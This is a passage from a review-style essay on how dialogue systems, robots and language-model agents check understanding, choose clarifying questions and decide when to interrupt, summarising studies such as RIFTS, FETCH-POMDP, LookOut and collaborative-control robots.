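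Their other example is more relevant to an agent that reads text. A user keeps correcting a slide presenter for doing the wrong thing, although the recogniser reports high confidence in the words. The probability of a signal failure falls, so asking for a repeat becomes less useful, and the system asks the user to confirm its guesses instead. After the third turn, the estimated probability that the whole conversation has broken down is high enough that the system stops guessing and troubleshoots. If that fails too, it apologises and gives up.

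These are worked examples, with no trial to show that users did better. Quartet still assigned probabilities to a set of goals for each task, but Paek and Horvitz kept those goals in one module and used the rest of the design for both the reception desk and the slide presenter. A coding agent could use the same reasoning without any list of goals. If the user has corrected the agent twice and the messages were legible, the agent has probably misunderstood the purpose of the task, and a third guess is likely to be wrong too.

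### Three ways to check a flight

A caller tells a booking system, "I need to fly to Portland on Friday." The system can check its understanding in three ways.

| Move | What the system says | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | "You want to fly to Portland on Friday. Is that right?" | An extra turn for each side, even when the system is right |
| Implicit confirmation | "What time on Friday would you like to leave for Portland?" | Hardly anything when the system is right; when it is wrong, the caller has to notice and correct it before answering |
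| Clarification | "Is that Portland, Oregon, or Portland, Maine?" | An extra turn for each side, and the system must first notice that there are two |

If the recogniser had returned "Portsmouth", either kind of confirmation would have given the caller a chance to catch the error. But if the system hears "Portland" correctly and assumes Oregon when the caller means Maine, neither will reveal the mistake, because both check only which word the caller said. The caller will say yes to the explicit confirmation, or answer the implicit one with a departure time, and get a booking to the wrong city. The explicit confirmation would work if it named the place the system was about to book, "Portland, Oregon", instead of repeating what the caller said.

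### What language models do in conversation

Horvitz returned to grounding 25 years later, as one of the researchers on the largest study of it in language models. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analysed 55,344 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with OpenAI's models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat. They compared these with 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which one person plays the assistant and another asks for help with tasks such as booking. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn with the grounding acts it contained.

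| Share of turns | Language model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for or gives a clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User asks for or gives a clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User restates the request | 5% | 4% |
| Assistant answers much more than the user asked | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that language models were three times less likely to clarify than the people using them. This is weak evidence that the models fell short of human assistants, since people who played assistants clarified no more often than the models did. The labels for clarifications are also the least reliable. Annotators had trouble telling clarifications from follow-up questions, and the sample used to check GPT-4o-mini's labels contained only seven clarifications.

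The differences in follow-up questions and corrections are more convincing. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the language models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. They also corrected the models six times as often as they corrected people. Some of that difference must come from the tasks, since booking a hotel leaves less room for misunderstanding than most of what people ask a chatbot.

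Misunderstandings tended to recur within a conversation. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% after a turn that had already done so. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. Difficult requests could produce this pattern even if one misunderstanding doesn't cause the next. Still, another correction is more likely after the first, which supports the presenter's rule of changing its approach after repeated corrections.

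Shaikh and colleagues also built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. They trained a model to predict, from the request alone, whether the user's next message would build on the answer, deal with a misunderstanding, clear up a doubt, or do none of these. They kept the requests for which the model's prediction was correct and most confident. An assistant passes if it asks a follow-up question where the user went on to build on the answer, asks for clarification where the user went on to deal with a misunderstanding or clear up a doubt, and does neither for the remaining requests.

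Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, compared with 33% for choosing at random. An assistant that never asked anything would score 24%, close to the models' average, because 139 of the 578 requests in the test set needed no question. The models were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and on about 2% of the rest.

Shaikh and colleagues used their predictor to tell a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when to ask, and the model's score rose to 54%. The increase shows that even a small model will ask when something prompts it at the right time. It is weaker evidence of how good the timing was, because a predictor of the same kind had selected the test requests. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether the question helped. It counts a clarifying question as the correct reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", though many people would be happy with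 a general answer.

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and some of the agents that Ji and colleagues tested in 2026 asked much more readily. Methods for measuring common ground have changed more slowly. Anikina, Leippert and Ostermann note in *Building Common Ground in Dialogue* that comparisons of language models often leave common ground out. A 2026 survey by Elizabeth, Lecorvé and colleagues, *Conversational Grounding in LLMs*, finds three methods in use. Some researchers count grounding acts, but studies define these acts differently. Others compare a system's record of beliefs with an ideal one, which ignores the system's ability to recover from a mistake. Others check whether the task succeeded, but an agent can guess right without having understood.

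### The argument for a shared record

İnan and colleagues argue for making conversation part of planning in roughly these steps:

1. People state goals in ordinary language, which is ambiguous, and they cannot settle every detail before work begins.
2. They cooperate anyway, because they can leave things unsaid when a misunderstanding is cheap to repair.
3. Questions and corrections are therefore steps in the plan, and an agent should choose them as it chooses its other actions.
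4. Something becomes common ground only when one side presents it and the other accepts it. One side's private inference is not enough.
5. Present-day agents keep private memories that don't separate what they inferred from what both sides agreed.

They conclude that an agent needs an explicit record of shared commitments, separate from its own beliefs, and should add a commitment only after the other side has accepted it.

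The first premise is hard to dispute after the trials with vague file names. The second is less secure for agents, because leaving things unsaid is efficient only when misunderstandings are easy to repair, and a deletion may be impossible to undo. The third describes how the POMDP managers already worked. The fourth doesn't establish the conclusion that an agent needs a separate record, since people keep track of what they have agreed without writing it down.

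A language model may not need a separate record, because its context window, the text it can draw on when it writes, already holds the whole conversation, and many agents also write out a plan. İnan and colleagues reply that a context window is less explicit and "perhaps too ephemeral" to hold commitments from one interaction to the next. They cite a study in which models that handle images and text failed to show grounding behaviour, but the study did not compare agents with and without a record, so it doesn't settle whether a separate one is needed.

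The objection is right that a transcript keeps everything both sides typed. But it doesn't mark which statements the other side accepted, so the model has to work that out each time it reads the transcript. Jokinen, Schneider and Mori (2024), in *Towards Harnessing Large Language Models for Comprehension of Conversational Grounding*, tested GPT-3.5 on this in two conversations about tables of data. It recognised five of six explicit acceptances, such as "ok got it", but only one of three cases where a person accepted something by moving on, and neither of two requests for clarification. When a person asked whether the table had no column for the type of work, the model recorded "type of work" as a column, though nobody had confirmed that there was one.

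GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, the test was tiny, and the model corrected its list when the answer came. The mistake still illustrates the risk that an agent will act between the question and the answer, on something one side has only raised.

A written plan is closer to what İnan and colleagues want, since the user can read it and object before the agent acts. It usually mixes the user's decisions with the agent's guesses, though, and approval of the whole doesn't reveal which guesses the user noticed. A few extra words per item would fix the first problem. For "clean up the old reports", the record might look like this:

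| Item | Where it came from | Evidence that the other side accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up the reports folder | The user's request | The agent's reply shows that it has the right folder |
| "Clean up" means moving files to the archive | The agent's suggestion | The user wrote "yes, archive them" |
| "Old" means dated before January | The agent's guess, in the plan | The user approved the plan without mentioning it |
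| The archive keeps files permanently | Neither side mentioned it | None, and the agent would not think to add this row |

Jokinen and Traum describe a computer version of such a record, a graph that links each turn of the conversation to the statements and things in it and marks them as explicitly grounded, implicitly grounded or ungrounded. An item is implicitly grounded if it is linked to an explicitly grounded one and nothing contradicts it. This rule spares people from confirming every detail, but it could also let the agent treat its guess about "old" as grounded because the user said "yes, archive them". A designer could turn the rule off for irreversible actions.

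So a labelled plan could probably be enough, without the new architecture that İnan and colleagues recommend. It is an open question whether the labels improve results, but a fairly simple trial could answer it by giving the same agent the same conversations with and without them. The last row of the table is a problem for any record, because a record can only hold what somebody has thought of.

### When the agent repeats the request correctly

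The scheduling example from İnan and colleagues is a good test. A user types "Set up a call with Priya for 2 PM on Thursday." The agent replies, "I'll set up a call with Priya for 2 PM on Thursday. Shall I go ahead?" and the user says yes. The user means 2 PM in New York, but the agent's calendar is set to London time, and neither has mentioned time zones.

This exchange went well by the older standards. The agent displayed the request word for word, which is the strongest evidence on Clark and Schaefer's list, and the user acknowledged it. Both believe the agent has understood. The grounding criterion requires only this shared belief, so the exchange meets it even though the belief is false.

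A correct repetition of a request is strong evidence that the system heard the words correctly, but it doesn't show how the system interpreted them. A system that mishears "Boston" as "Austin" will say "Austin" when it repeats the request, so the user can catch the mistake. But an agent with the wrong time zone will repeat "2 PM on Thursday" exactly as an agent with the right one would. Similarly, rereading "delete the old one" doesn't show an agent which report the user means.

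Traum raised a related doubt about the ranking in the days of speech systems. A demonstration is usually better evidence than a display, because it shows some understanding, while a display shows only perception. But a relevant next turn may show "mere obliviousness" if it would have been just as relevant if the other person had said nothing. This doubt is more serious with language models, because they produce relevant, well-worded replies whether or not they share the user's assumptions.

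The cue therefore needs changing more than the theory does. Before checking its understanding, the agent can consider whether it would say the same thing if its assumption were wrong. If so, saying it won't reveal the mistake. "I'll book the call for 2 PM London time, which is 9 AM in New York" passes this test, because a user who expected an afternoon call in New York will object. Naming the exact files instead of saying "the old reports" also passes.

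An agent can identify many of the assumptions it should state by checking its next action. A calendar entry needs a time zone, and a deletion needs a file path. If the user never supplied the value, the agent must have filled it in and can say so. The agent only has to compare the action with the conversation, and does not need a list of possible goals. This check misses assumptions that do not appear in the action, such as the belief that nobody else uses the March report.

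Mentioning every value the agent filled in would also bury the important ones. Users already get far more text than they asked for, and their approval means less as the text grows. Traum, in *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, gives the example of a computer that makes people click "okay" on a message they cannot understand before it lets them continue. The click acknowledges the message but doesn't show that they understood it. The grounding criterion requires more evidence of understanding when more depends on the answer, which suggests where to direct the user's attention. The agent should mention the time zone when the other person lives abroad, and the file path when it is about to delete the file.

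The agent also needs evidence that the user understood its message. A user could reply "yes" without reading it. A reply like "Could we make it later? I'm not at my desk by nine" shows that the user read the New York time.

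## Which question to ask and how to put it

An agent that has good reason to ask must still choose its question. "March or April?", "Shall I delete the March report?" and "What should I do with the old reports?" could all follow the same vague request, but they differ in what the user must do to answer and in which mistakes the answer can reveal.

### Six forms of question

People use many kinds of question to sort out misunderstandings. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2020) cite Purver's 2004 research and call human clarification requests one of the main ways people prevent and repair misunderstandings caused by ambiguity. A machine can choose from at least six forms of question. The examples below are for an agent told to "clean up the old reports".

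| Form | Example | What the user has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat request | "Could you say that again?" | The same words, or clearer ones |
| Yes/no check | "Shall I delete the March report?" | A verdict on one guess |
| Choice among options | "Do you mean the March report or the April one?" | A pick from a list |
| Attribute question | "Which month is the report from?" | One fact about the thing they have in mind |
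| Open question | "What should I do with the old reports?" | An answer in their own words |
| Request for a specific act of help | "Please plug in the backup drive so that I can copy the reports." | An action |

Yes/no checks and choices are closed questions, because they contain the possible answers. An attribute question can be open ("What colour is it?") or closed ("Is it red or yellow?").

People often shorten these questions, which is risky in typed text. If a user types "delete the March report" and the agent replies "March?", the user would need a few more words to tell whether the agent has found two March reports or is flagging the deletion as a mistake.

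An agent asking for help may know exactly what the user wants and lack only the means to do it. The person who can help may also know nothing about the task, such as a passer-by in a corridor. If a robot blocked by a chair says "I can't get through", the passer-by has to work out what is wrong. Anyone who can see the chair can act on "Please move the blue chair away from the door." The same applies to a software agent that needs an administrator to grant it access to one folder.

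### Asking about the task instead of the words

Skantze's *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies* examined how people respond to garbled messages when they are free to choose. Eight pairs of Swedish speakers each worked through five tasks. One person, the user, moved around a simulated campus and could see only the immediate surroundings. The other, the operator, had the whole map and gave directions. The operator could not hear the user and instead read the output of a speech recogniser with a word error rate of about 42%.

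When operators could not understand a message at all, they said so, gave the next directions anyway, or asked about the user's position, each about equally often. In one case, "I pass the wooden house now" reached the operator as "yes crossing address now", and the operator asked whether the user could see a restaurant sign. The operator could use the answer to check a guess about where the user was without knowing what the original message had said.

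*Exploring non-understanding recovery*, a fuller account of the same experiment, reports that operators failed to understand the next message significantly less often after asking a question about position. The other two responses brought no such improvement. The questions probably helped because asking about landmarks draws words the recogniser knows and helps the operator interpret the answer. Shorter replies don't explain the difference, because users' answers to these questions averaged 8.6 words, compared with 7.4 after an operator admitted not understanding.

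After each task, users rated how well they had done. Ratings tended to be lower when the task took longer and when the operator had signalled more failures to understand. The recogniser's error rate and the true number of failures did not predict low ratings. But the operators chose their own responses, and they may have asked about position mostly when they already had a fair idea of it, which would make the next message easier to understand.

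Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, removed that problem by randomizing the choice. Forty-six people used a telephone system to book conference rooms. For one of two groups, the system picked one of ten responses at random whenever it could not interpret what the caller had said. The researchers counted a recovery if the system correctly understood the caller's next turn. The table gives eight of the ten responses.

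| Response when the system has not understood | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Move on to a different question, such as offering a particular room | 64.4% |
| Explain the state of the booking and list the possible answers | 58.5% |
| List the possible answers briefly | 56.5% |
| Put the same question again | 49.2% |
| Ask the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Say only that it may not have understood | 35.7% |
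| Ask the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stay silent | 31.2% |

The differences among the top three were not statistically significant. All three gave the caller something new to respond to, while a request to repeat invited the same words that had just failed. Repeating is useless if the system could not have handled the request anyway, as when one caller said "erase" to a system that accepted only "cancel" and "delete". It can help when the problem was a passing noise, such as a door slamming mid-sentence. In the second group, an experimenter who could hear the callers chose the response and often asked for a repeat when one was likely to help. The system understood repeated turns significantly better than rephrased ones in that group.

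The measure slightly overstates how well the winning strategy works. If the system stops trying to find out whether the caller wants a small or large room and offers a particular room instead, a clear "no" counts as a recovery, even though the system still doesn't know what size to look for. This does little harm when the caller can keep refusing rooms.

These recovery rates depend on speech recognition errors, so they are little evidence about typed requests. The operators' approach of testing a guess about the task, instead of going back over the wording, doesn't depend on speech. But it can leave users unaware of a misunderstanding. Skantze's users believed that the operators had almost always understood them. On the campus, a missing landmark would soon reveal a wrong guess, but a user may get no such sign when an agent guesses wrongly about a file.

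Sometimes the exact words matter too. *Exploring non-understanding recovery* describes experiments by Schlangen and Fernández in which pairs of people talked through bursts of noise. With the same amount of noise, they asked for clarification far more often when one was dictating to the other than when they were solving a problem together. Giving an agent a file path or an account number is more like dictation, so an agent that is unsure of one should ask for it directly.

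### What people ask about unfamiliar things

The operators on the campus had a map, so they could put a guess as a yes/no question, and they did this in about two-thirds of their questions about position. Gervits, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution*, studied people who had much less information. Each of 22 participants controlled a virtual robot in a spacecraft and had to put six tools in their proper places, following instructions from an experimenter over text chat. The tools had invented names, such as "temporal emitter", and the room held three versions of each type.

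Half of what the participants typed consisted of questions beginning with a word such as "what", "which" or "where". Yes/no questions made up 15% and questions offering a choice of answers 3%, and the rest were statements. Participants needed an average of 1.72 questions to resolve an ambiguity, although the researchers had expected about three. They asked most often about colour, though only half of the objects varied in colour.

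Gervits and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of people learning a task, in which 81% of the questions were yes/no and only 13% asked "what" or "where". They attribute the difference to the tasks and to how familiar people were with them. This is plausible, because asking a yes/no question requires a guess, and someone who has never heard of a temporal emitter doesn't have one. A coding agent is in the same position before it opens the reports folder. Once it has looked, it can ask the user to choose among the files it found.

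Gervits and colleagues also built a program that chooses questions by entropy. If a property such as colour has possible values with probabilities *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the two kinds of question score as follows:

"What colour is it?" = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

"Is it red?" (averaged over the colours) = Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> [−*p*<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>*i*</sub> − (1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>) log(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)]

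With four equally likely colours, the first question yields 2 bits of information on average and the second about 0.81. The program therefore asked far fewer yes/no questions than people did. In a simulation of the spacecraft, it needed an average of 1.75 questions to identify each object, close to the human figure. A simpler program that asked about unknown properties at random needed 2.75.

The random program is easy to beat when most properties are the same for every object, because most of its questions then can't tell the objects apart. In invented worlds where only three properties varied, it needed 5.09 questions on average, compared with 1.80 for the better program. Where seven varied, the gap narrowed to 2.66 compared with 1.85. The simulated user always knew the answer, and the scores didn't account for how much trouble a question caused.

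### Why "this one?" fails with many candidates

The rewards of FETCH-POMDP, the robot that fetched bowls, markers and spoons, do account for that trouble. The robot gained 10 points for fetching the right item, lost 12.5 for fetching a wrong one, and lost 6 for pointing at an item and asking "this one?" Whitney and colleagues, who designed the robot, did not work out what follows from these rewards as the number of candidate items grows. The calculation here does, assuming that all items are equally likely and answers are truthful, and ignoring waiting and any discount on later rewards.

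A guess among *n* items is right with probability 1/*n*, so it is worth 22.5/*n* − 12.5. If the robot asks about one item, it loses 6 points, gets a "yes" with probability 1/*n*, and is otherwise left with *n* − 1 items. Writing *V*(*n*) for the better of guessing and asking:

Value of asking "this one?" = −6 + 10/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) *V*(*n* − 1)

With one item left, *V* is 10. With two, asking is therefore worth −6 + 5 + 5, or 4.

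| Equally likely items | Guess now | Ask "this one?" | Open question with a clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | −5 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | −6.9 | −3.5 | 4 |
| 5 | −8 | −6.8 | 4 |
| 6 | −8.75 | −10 | 4 |

With six items, guessing scores higher than asking, even though the guess will be wrong five times out of six. A robot limited to this question therefore stops asking when it is most uncertain. A designer who saw it guessing might raise the penalty for mistakes, which would make the robot ask, but asking would still be worth only −10.

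An open question, such as "Which one would you like?", is worth 4 points however many items there are, because one clear answer earns 10 points and asking deducts 6. Even if the deduction doubled to 12 points, the question would be worth −2 and would score higher than pointing when there are four or more items.

This comparison assumes that the open question gets a clear answer. If the reply is useless, the robot has lost 6 points and still has *n* candidates. Given that risk, the open question is better only if the chance of a clear answer is above 6 ÷ (10 − *V*(*n*)), which is 60% with three items, 44% with four and 32% with six. With two items, an open question can never beat "this one?", because a "no" already identifies the other item. So a yes/no check suits an agent that has narrowed the options to two files, while an agent facing a folder of twenty should ask something broader, even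 if it expects many vague replies.

Attribute questions are a compromise between the two. Suppose the six items come in three colours, two of each. Asking for the colour narrows the choice to two items, and asking "this one?" about either of them identifies the right one. This plan is worth −6 + 4 = −2, much better than the −8.75 for guessing, and the person only has to name a colour.

In *Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation*, Yang, Lou and Choi (2022) tested this idea on a real robot arm. The robot could point at an object or ask about its colour or location. In 70 trials with eight to ten objects on the table, it chose correctly 64 times and asked 2.03 questions on average. With FETCH-POMDP's pointing questions alone, it chose correctly 57 times and asked 3.20. The seven-trial difference could be partly luck, but a larger test on about 1,500 photographs gave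 a similar result, with 92.7% correct after 1.71 questions against 87.2% after 2.61.

### Questions the user can answer

Older systems favoured closed questions partly because they could make little use of a free reply. Yang and colleagues note that one earlier planner modelled only "yes" and "no" and ignored any correction the user added, while FETCH-POMDP modelled replies as single words drawn from its whole vocabulary. A language model can use all of a reply such as "no, the one behind it, with the chipped rim", most of which these systems could not use, so open questions are now practical for the first time in many tasks.

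A user may not know the answer to a clarifying question, even if the model could interpret one. Dogan, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *A Model-Agnostic Approach for Semantically Driven Disambiguation in Human-Robot Interaction*, showed ten people a video tour of a home, then asked each of them to tell a robot to fetch eight objects. Of the 80 instructions, 29 gave the right place, 16 named the wrong place, and 13 mentioned no place. The other 22 were ambiguous, such as "on a shelf" in a home with shelves in several rooms. The researchers had picked a home too cluttered to memorise, to imitate somebody who has forgotten where they left a mug.

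These people would often have given no answer or a wrong one to "Where is it?", so Dogan and colleagues barred their robot from asking it, even though it is the most informative question in theory. The robot asks about things the person is more likely to remember, such as whether the mug is clean or full, and infers the location from the answers. It chooses the feature that should reduce its uncertainty most, and stops after two questions.

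The test used 713 descriptions of objects in other homes. With a small model trained on objects and their usual places, the first guess at the room was right 22% of the time without questions, 58% with questions about random features, and 72% with questions about features the method chose. The answers came from a table of features that annotators had filled in, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have remembered those features.

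The same idea helps when a user can't say which report they want deleted. They may not know its name or date, but they probably know whether they have already sent it to the client. An agent that can search the outgoing mail can ask them that and use the answer to find the report.

### Letting the candidates pick the question

Dogan and colleagues also let language models choose questions from the same list of features. With Llama 3.1 70B, the first guess at the room was right 50% of the time when the model chose the questions, the same as with no questions, and 73% when the formula chose them. With GPT-4o, the two methods did about equally well, at 52% and 50%.

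Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, suggest a reason for results like these. A model's training data contains many solutions to problems but few good clarifying questions, so the model may be better at producing solutions than at judging questions. Their method therefore uses solutions to choose the question. The model writes a varied set of candidate solutions that fit the request, then several possible questions. Like Dong and colleagues' agent, it predicts the answer to each question under every candidate, but it asks the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly.

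The paper's opening example is a request for "a function to search for an item in a list", which four programs would satisfy. One returns true or false, one returns the item's position or nothing, one returns the position and stops with an error if the item is missing, and one returns a list of every position. The paper offers several questions without scoring them, but the scores are easy to work out by hand if the four programs are equally likely. Asking whether the function should return a position or a true/false value separates one program from the other three, and is worth about 0.81 bits. Asking what should happen when the item is missing gets a different answer for each program, so it is worth 2 bits and identifies the intended program.

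The user might also reply that the function should return −1, a common convention that none of the four programs follows. The question allows for that reply because it is open, whereas a choice among the four behaviours would need a "something else" option.

Kobalczyk and colleagues show that, if all the solutions are equally likely, a question with more possible answers can be more informative, provided the answers split the solutions evenly. At the extreme, an agent could list every solution and ask which is right, but the user would have to read them all. They prefer questions with a few possible answers that still divide the solutions well.

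*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* directly compared open and closed questions about code. A closed question gave an input with an expected output and asked whether the pair was correct. An open question gave only the input and asked for the output. After four questions, open questions could lead to more accurate programs than closed ones, and choosing questions by the method above did better than letting the model simply write one.

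In both results, the answers came from running the correct program, which always gives the right output, while a person might have to work it out by hand. Kobalczyk and colleagues mention that people may answer wrongly or say "I don't know", but they leave this out of their model. The method's advantage was also smaller with more capable models, and those they tested, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, are long out of date, so present-day models may gain little from it on simple code. In planning tasks, though, GPT-6.1 Sol still asked many questions that made no difference to the plan, so newer models still need help choosing questions.

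In an animal-guessing game, the method worked considerably better when it treated the sampled animals as equally likely than when it weighted them by the model's own probabilities. A model's probabilities reflect what most people mean, so weighting by them steers the questions away from less common things that a particular user might want.

### Training a model to ask useful questions

Sampling solutions before every question takes many calls to the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* does the costly part during training instead. It adds a small model, the clarifier, that watches an agent at work and may put a question to the user after each tool call. The reward for a question is:

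(log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)) ÷ length of the goal

Here the goal is a written statement of what the user really wants, and its length is measured in tokens, or pieces of text. Asking nothing scores zero, so a question that only adds distracting text can score below zero. During training, the simulated user gives information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. Otherwise, the clarifier could have earned rewards by asking "Could you tell me more?" every time.

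The researchers trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on shop-service tasks, then paired it with five different agents on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task, and the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. An untrained clarifier nearly five times the size asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate fell slightly, from 23.6% to 23.0%.

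For one agent, they also trained a clarifier on another model's ratings of question quality. It matched the information-gain version on the shop tasks, at 18.3%, but reached only 8.0% on the airline tasks, compared with 17.3% for the information-gain version and 14.3% for an agent with no clarifier. With 50 airline tasks, these gaps are only a few tasks each. They are still consistent with the concern behind the approach, that a well-written question can fail to get the agent the information it needs.

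Clarification had little room to improve the results, so the gain of 3.7 points is more substantial than it looks. Averaged across the two kinds of task, the agent scored 15.4% with no clarifier, 17.8% with the trained one, and 18.0% when given the user's full intention in writing. Most of its failures had causes that no question could fix. The reward also requires a written record of the true goal, which exists in a benchmark but seldom in ordinary use.

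### When a request for details implies consent

All these methods assume that the agent should do what the user wants once it knows what that is. Jackson and Williams examine what happens when it shouldn't. In their example, a person tells a robot to punch "the student", and the robot asks whether they mean Alice or Bob. If the person says Alice, the robot refuses because punching her is forbidden. But by asking, it has already suggested that it would punch one of them, and refusing to punch Alice doesn't rule out punching Bob.

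The fault arose because robots of this kind asked about an unclear phrase as soon as they detected it, and checked whether the action was allowed only after the person answered. Jackson and Williams explain the misleading effect through the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation. Listeners assume that a speaker asks only for relevant information, so asking "Alice or Bob?" implies that the robot might act on the answer. The question also has no value of information, because the robot will refuse the request whichever student the person names.

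Their remedy is to try out each reading of the command in a simulation before saying anything:

- If no reading is both allowed and possible, the robot refuses and gives its reasons for each.
- If one reading is, the robot says that it assumes this one and carries it out.
- If several are, the robot asks the person to choose among those and leaves out the rest.

In a test of the first rule, 80 people each watched one of two videos. In both, a man alone in an office tells a robot to steal the cash box for him. In one video, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal thought the robot more intelligent and its reply more appropriate, and they were much less likely to think the robot considered the theft permissible.

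People also considered the theft less permissible themselves after the robot refused than after it asked a question. The evidence for this was weaker but still strong, with a Bayes factor of 18.7, meaning the results were 18.7 times as probable if the effect existed as if it did not. The experiment had no neutral version, so it can't show whether the question weakened people's standards or the refusal strengthened them. Jackson and Williams cite their own earlier studies as evidence that such questions do weaken people's standards.

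A text agent can make the same mistake. Suppose a user preparing for an inspection types "take the failed safety tests out of the report", and the agent finds two reports with failed tests. "The March report or the April one?" is a good question by any measure of information, but asking it implies that the agent is willing to hide the failures. The agent should first raise the problem with hiding them. The experiment didn't include a text agent, so the size of the effect there is unknown, but the inference from a question to a willingness to act doesn't depend on the agent having a body.

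The second rule needs more care. If the robot is told to fetch "the vase" and there is a fragile one that it must not touch and a plastic one, it fetches the plastic one without waiting for a reply. Jackson and Williams accept that the robot may be wrong, for instance if the person meant a third vase that it can't see, and they suggest asking for confirmation where a mistake would be serious. Deleting files is such a case. A company rule that protects one of two old backups doesn't mean the user wanted the other one deleted.

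The rules also work only if the command has few possible readings. "Take the thing to the place" could have thousands of readings, too many to simulate or read out. For such commands, Jackson and Williams suggest that the robot either name the phrases it can't interpret, or offer two or three likely readings that it has already checked and ask whether the person meant something else.

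## Who takes the initiative, and when to interrupt

A well-chosen question can still come at the wrong time. The user may be busy, or the agent may already have finished the work that the answer would have changed. Research on mixed-initiative interaction covers when a system should interrupt someone and what it should do if nobody replies.

### Initiative, autonomy and turns

Initiative is control over what happens next in a shared task, and it is mixed when either party can take it. An agent can speak first without taking the initiative. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a timer, which goes off by itself, but only after the user has decided what will happen and when.

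Autonomy is how much a system does without involving a person. A coding agent that spends hours working through a detailed list of instructions has a lot of autonomy but takes little initiative. An assistant that notices a clash in someone's calendar and only suggests another time takes the initiative with almost no autonomy.

By this definition, an agent takes the initiative when it chooses to ask about a vague request that it could have acted on. A program that must ask for confirmation before every deletion is not taking the initiative, because it has no choice.

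### LookOut's three choices

LookOut, the scheduling assistant that Horvitz described in 1999, worked alongside Microsoft's email and calendar program. Whenever the user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

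The choice depends on how good each action would be if the user wanted help and if they didn't. The values here are illustrative, on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1:

| | User wants help | User does not want help |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Act | 1 | 0.2 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants help, doing nothing has an expected utility of 1 − 0.8*p*, asking has 0.8, and acting has 0.2 + 0.8*p*. LookOut should therefore do nothing when *p* is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75. The lower threshold matters only when nobody has asked for anything, so an agent that already has a request needs only the upper one, between asking and acting.

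Both thresholds depend on what the user is doing. If the user is concentrating on other work, an unwanted question might be worth only 0.6 and an unwanted action 0. LookOut should then start asking when *p* reaches 0.4 instead of 0.25, but still act at 0.75. If questions are annoying enough, it should never ask. For example, if a question were worth 0.5 in both columns of the original table, LookOut would do nothing when *p* is below 0.5 and act when it is above. Users could set the utilities themselves or choose the two thresholds directly.

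LookOut also had to decide how long to wait. Horvitz recorded how long several people read a message before turning to the calendar. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut waited a few seconds before offering help, depending on the message's length. If it asked a question and got no reply, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer for a reply when the user was more likely to want help.

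Horvitz reports no trial comparing LookOut with a simpler assistant. The design also relied on mistakes being easy to correct. A user could close an unwanted calendar window in a moment, or click an icon if LookOut had wrongly stayed silent.

Tang, Cao and colleagues treat the two thresholds as a special case with only one decision to make. A system that stays silent can keep watching and step in later, so silence may be worth more than its immediate result. They also separate permission from utility, so that no benefit makes up for a lack of permission, whereas in Horvitz's calculation a large enough benefit can outweigh any drawback.

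### Robots that questioned their operator

*Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 1999) proposed that a remotely driven robot should treat its operator as a limited and imprecise source of information. *Robot as Partner* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur) gives the example of a robot whose sensors give conflicting readings about whether something is blocking its path. On its own, the robot can wait until the path looks clear, find a way round, or drive on and risk damage. If an operator is available, it can send a camera image and ask whether the path is blocked.

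The operator might not reply, so each question had a priority and could have an expiry time. If a question went unanswered, the robot might act more autonomously. *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003) describes tests with two robots and one operator, in which the system put the most urgent question first. One robot detected movement and asked the operator whether this was an intruder it should follow. Fong and colleagues suggest that, without an answer, the robot might sensibly start following and continue until the operator told it to stop, but they don't report trying this.

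In *Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003), eight people each spent about an hour with a robot in a cluttered laboratory. A light flashed on their handheld screen when the robot had a question, and they had to stop driving to answer it. Some people put off answering while they steered through tight spaces, but others stopped at once. Some questions expired before anyone noticed them. The robot logged these, but the three people who looked at the log rarely did so again.

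Repeated questions caused more trouble. The battery's voltage rose and fell as the robot turned, so the robot kept asking about low power. One person compared the questions to spam and ignored them. Another ignored all questions until the safety rules stopped the robot and it would not move without an answer.

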